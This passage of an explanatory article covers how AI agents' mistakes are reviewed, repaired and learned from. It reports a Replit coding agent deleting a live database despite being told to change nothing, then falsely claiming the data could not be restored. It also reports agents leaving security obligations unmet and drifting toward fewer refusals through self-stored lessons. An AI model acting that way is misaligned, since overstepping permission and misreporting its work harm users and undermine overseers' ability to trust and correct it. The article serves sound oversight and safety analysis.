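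Agent Gym also limits false alarms. When a model finds a possible violation, it repeats the check twice and reports the violation only if all three checks agree. If errors were independent and each check wrongly flagged 10% of correct decisions, all three would wrongly flag only 0.1%. But if each check caught 80% of real violations, all three would catch only 51%. One model's errors are unlikely to be independent, so in practice the repeated checks would remove fewer false alarms and miss fewer real violations than these figures suggest.

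Omran and colleagues built a working version for invoices but did not report whether it reduced errors. The system doesn't yet track how well each rule performs, so an expert who approves a rule because of one unlucky case would have to find the mistake some other way.

### Reviewing a deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and that it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

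The Army's opening questions are easy to answer here. Lemkin intended the agent to change nothing, and the agent ran a command that erased live data. It is harder to establish why. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups, which lead to different remedies:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | In this incident |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training, standing instructions and the software around the model | The agent could reach the live database while it was doing development work, and nothing enforced the ban on changes |
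| Context | The task, the tools and the information available | According to Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation |
| Cognitive error | A visible failure to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent may have misread the empty results, and it acted without permission |

The agent's statement that it panicked is weak evidence about the third group, because the agent wrote it after the event, in reply to an upset user, and any model can produce a plausible explanation of its own motives. To test that explanation, investigators would need a timestamped log of the commands, the queries that returned no results, and the state of the database before and after. They would also need to know which model version was running and whether Lemkin's instruction was still in its context.

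A lesson in the agent's memory would be a poor remedy for this incident, because "Do not change the database without permission" would repeat an instruction the agent had already received. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, which would stop the same command from reaching live data even if the agent ignored its instructions again. A reviewer who asks only what the agent should learn could easily overlook this kind of solution.

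### Repairs and unfinished duties

The agent's false statement about the rollback could have caused more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have asked the agent to rebuild the database, and new records could have overwritten or contradicted the ones he restored.

An agent could make a similar mistake with the sales report by blaming the stored times instead of the report's code and subtracting five hours from each time. The Chicago report would look right, but every part of the program that correctly expected universal time would show sales five hours early. If the agent lost its connection and ran the repair again, it would shift the times by another five hours.

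An agent should attempt a repair only if its diagnosis is likely enough to be right. If a correct repair brings a benefit of *b* and a mistaken one does harm of *h*, the probability that the diagnosis is right should be above *h* / (*b* + *h*). If *h* is nine times *b*, for example, the agent has to be more than 90% sure. Working on a copy of the data reduces *h*, so the agent can try repairs it is less sure of.

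Sometimes the damage comes from something the agent failed to do. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, define an obligation as an action that safety requires but the agent has not performed. For example, an agent may legitimately decrypt a backup to repair some invoices, but then not delete the readable copy.

One study examined coding tasks in which the agent's program worked, and used a language model to classify the security failures. With GLM-5.3, the agent left an obligation unmet in 57% of runs and took a forbidden action in 30%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. A reviewer who looks only for forbidden actions would therefore miss many of the failures.

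Models are poor at spotting obligations that an agent has left unmet. On 120 real trajectories with 339 unmet obligations, which two software engineers had checked, the best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of them. No existing model listed exactly the right obligations in more than 10% of trajectories. Five models found an average of 43% when the first obligation arose within the last four actions, but 25% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end.

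Feng and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could help an agent finish the job. The agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, attempted 186 coding tasks. When the agent first tried to stop, it received no advice, a general reminder to recheck for safety problems, or a list of unmet obligations from a reviewer model. One reviewer, ObligationGuard, was a small model that the researchers had trained on 40,000 artificial trajectories.

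| Advice before finishing | Programs that worked | Programs that worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| General reminder | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| List from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| List from ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

Asking the agent to look again produced 3 more secure programs, while ObligationGuard's lists produced 16 more. In one task, the agent had added a "remember me" option to a login page, but the server accepted sessions that should have expired. A weaker reviewer suggested clearing the cookie at logout, which left the fault in place. Following ObligationGuard's instruction, the agent made the server reject expired sessions.

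Repairs based on ObligationGuard's lists made 17 broken or insecure programs both working and secure, but they also broke three working programs and made one secure program insecure. Someone therefore has to run the tests again after a repair, even when the advice comes from the best reviewer available.

### Who has to hear about a mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules asking their models to admit mistakes. In its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, including any errors, and to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be open about significant side effects of their actions, and to admit when they have broken an instruction or accidentally done something consequential.

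Neither document gives a model general permission to rewrite itself in response to a review. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to influence its own training in ways that the people responsible for it would prohibit, and not to undermine their ability to correct or retrain it. These are the developers' aims, and the evidence on omissions shows that models do not always meet them.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies instead. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use it. The requirement is close to a legal duty to follow late outcomes, although the extent of monitoring depends on the system and its risks.

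Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate.

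Both articles apply to high-risk systems, so their practical effect depends on the delayed dates for those systems, December 2027 and August 2028. The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. None of these rules would normally cover wrong monthly totals for one shop, so the company would have to decide whom to tell.

### How far a review may go

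A review can lead to changes of very different reach. In this table, each row gives the agent or the process around it more freedom than the one before:

| Result of the review | Who decides | What it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The reader | Nothing until someone acts | Send a correction |
| Approved repair | A person, for each repair | One product or set of data | Restore a copy, if there is one |
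| Proposed lesson | A person, for each lesson | Later tasks, once someone approves it | Switch off the lesson |
| Lesson the agent stores itself | The agent | Later tasks, from the next session | Delete the lesson and check everything based on it |
| Weight update | The developer or an automatic process | Every user of the model | Restore an old checkpoint and lose later improvements |

The case for letting any agent report what it finds is strong, because people can't repair a fault they don't know about. The main objection is that reports take up staff's attention. If 85% of warnings are false, as in the GLM-5.3 example, staff may stop reading them and miss the real ones. A company can deal with this by letting only certain findings interrupt someone and logging the rest.

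If a person must approve each repair, the agent can use its knowledge of the code to fix a fault faster than an engineer who has never seen it. But approval protects the company only if the approver can recognise a mistake. The colleague who approved the original change to the sales software overlooked the month-end report, and might also approve a repair that shifted all the stored times. The agent should therefore show the approver the evidence for its diagnosis and the result of a trial on copied data.

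If a person must approve each lesson, they can catch a rule that came from bad luck before it affects other tasks. But that person becomes a bottleneck, and people also judge decisions by their outcomes. Agent Gym's check against past cases addresses part of this problem because it can show that a sensible-sounding rule would also change decisions that were right. But the check works only for rules with exact conditions, and a lesson such as "find all the code that reads a field" has none.

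An agent that stores its own lessons can learn from thousands of runs that no person has time to read. In Anthropic's database task, the gain was large when the agent found out the right answer each time. But Nakayashiki found that some current models write harmful lessons after chance failures, and Shao and colleagues found that an agent refused far fewer harmful requests after storing strategies from ordinary work. Neither case involved bad intent by the agent or an outside attack.

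What a lesson is about matters as much as who wrote it. If the agent notes that the month-end report reads a certain field, another session can check the note against the code. A note that customers prefer refunds, or that the agent no longer needs permission for some action, changes the agent's goals or permissions. A company could let the agent store notes that can be checked against the code and send anything about goals, permissions or safety to a person. Omran and colleagues similarly let an expert approve a correction for particular cases, but require approval from several people for permanent changes to the rule book or the agent's own logic.

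Weight updates seem most likely to teach an agent something general, as the results on unfamiliar puzzles in Continual-ARC suggest. But nobody can read what an update taught the agent or remove that lesson alone. Cursor's rapid retraining suits signals that arrive within about an hour, but a review of late consequences doesn't need that speed. The company has already waited three weeks for the complaint, so it loses little if developers take another week to test what the model would learn from it.

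Changing the agent too early can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could cover an agent's memory as well as its weights. A provider would be wise to save a copy of both before anyone, including the agent, corrects them.
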